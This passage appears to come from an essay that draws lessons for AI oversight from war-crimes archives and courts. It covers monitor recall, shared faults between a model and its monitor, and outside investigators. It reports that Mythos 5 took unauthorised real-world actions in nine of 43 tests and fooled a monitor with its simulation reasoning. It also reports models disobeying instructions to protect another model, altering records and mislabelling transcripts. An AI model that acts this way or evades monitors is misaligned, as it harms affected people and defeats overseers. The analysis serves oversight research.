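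### Who might deceive the filter

AI developers, like archives, have to deal with hostile people. Anthropic (2026) describes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals using Claude in cyber operations.

Overseeing AI adds the possibility that the model itself will try to mislead a monitor. Anthropic found no attempts to avoid oversight in its four incidents. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade some monitoring, but largely in tests where researchers had instructed them to do so.

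A video stays the same whichever filter an archive uses, but a model can change in response to a monitor if developers use the monitor's verdicts in training, even if the model has never tried to mislead anyone. Anthropic modified the classifier it uses during training to avoid encouraging evasion. A developer therefore has to keep measuring recall as its models change, while an archive can reuse an estimate as long as its collection and filter stay the same.

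### When the filter resembles what it watches

When two reviewers in an archive make the same mistake, it is usually because they used the same translation or map. A munitions detector has nothing in common with the soldiers in a video, so it doesn't share their mistakes. But AI developers often have one language model monitor another, and the monitor may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Sometimes the two are from the same family, as when Claude reviewed the 9.2 million Claude transcripts.

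Anthropic tested its newer offline monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that it was in a simulation. The company's live blocking monitors did catch this behaviour reliably.

Shared faults can make a monitor look better in testing than it is in use. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of ordinary harmful runs but only 50% of those in which the agent's own reasoning has led it to a false conclusion. If such runs make up a tenth of the harmful test runs, the monitor will catch about 90% of harmful runs in testing. If they make up half of real incidents, it will catch about 73% in use.

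Verifiers already use this remedy when they check a video against a satellite image, which is valuable because it has a different origin. OpenAI's activation probes use different information from the AI reviewer that follows them. Anthropic's first scan for web addresses was cruder than Claude, but persuasive text has no effect on a simple scan.

### No opposing party

A commander on trial has lawyers with a strong reason to search the material the prosecution set aside, and a judge who can order access to it. AI developers don't regularly face an opponent like this. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports in September 2026, but the framework is voluntary. The Philadelphia police could search their own tip records but not Anthropic's transcripts.

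Outsiders have still made a large difference. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 that the UK's AI Security Institute reported after its own tests. The model's actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so the rate can't be applied to other tests. But 43 runs are few enough for people to examine closely.

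METR's investigation comes closest to a defence search. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. Preparing for that access had already exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search. But METR has this access only because Anthropic chose to sign a contract, initially for eight weeks, whereas a defendant has a right to disclosure whether or not the prosecutor consents. METR also has no client who faces prison if it misses something.

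### Are archives a good test?

The best argument for learning from archives is that they combine the features that make AI monitoring difficult: far too much material, very few important items, serious consequences for mistakes and some actively hostile sources. Several failures that AI developers reported in 2026 also resemble failures in archives and courts. One search left out part of the collection, reviewers dismissed genuine flags, and nobody noticed a police form that almost anyone could have understood. Studying only whether people can understand very advanced AI would have taught researchers little about these problems.

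However, almost all the lessons about measurement from archives depend on experts recognising a relevant item when they see it. Suppose AI-written code contains flaws so subtle that reviewers notice only half of them. Estimating the number of flaws in unflagged code from a random sample would then give about half the true figure, and the confidence interval would not account for the error. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the reviewers would overlook the same proportion.

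A munitions detector also has no aims, so although its mistakes may be systematic, it has no stake in whether a general goes to prison. A language model used as a monitor might have a stake in the outcome of what it reviews. Anthropic has collected case studies in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model, or failed in other ways, such as altering records or mislabelling a transcript. A monitor of that kind could perform well on routine cases and fail on the few that matter most. No archive has tested its methods against a filter that might behave this way.

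Random sampling would still work against such a monitor, as long as people drew and judged the sample without the monitor's help, because the method doesn't depend on why the monitor missed items. But the sample would have to be enormous to find misbehaviour that occurs once in 500,000 responses, and the reviewers would still have to recognise it.

Archives are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in oversight than for showing that it is safe. If trained people miss evidence when the material is understandable and the filter has no aims, a similar arrangement is unlikely to do better with a more capable system that might work against its overseers. Success in an archive is much weaker evidence, because reviewers there don't face the hardest parts of overseeing AI. Some failures may not carry over either. For example, an archive might lose a case because nobody recorded a video's origin,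 but AI developers can largely avoid this problem by logging everything their models do from the first command.
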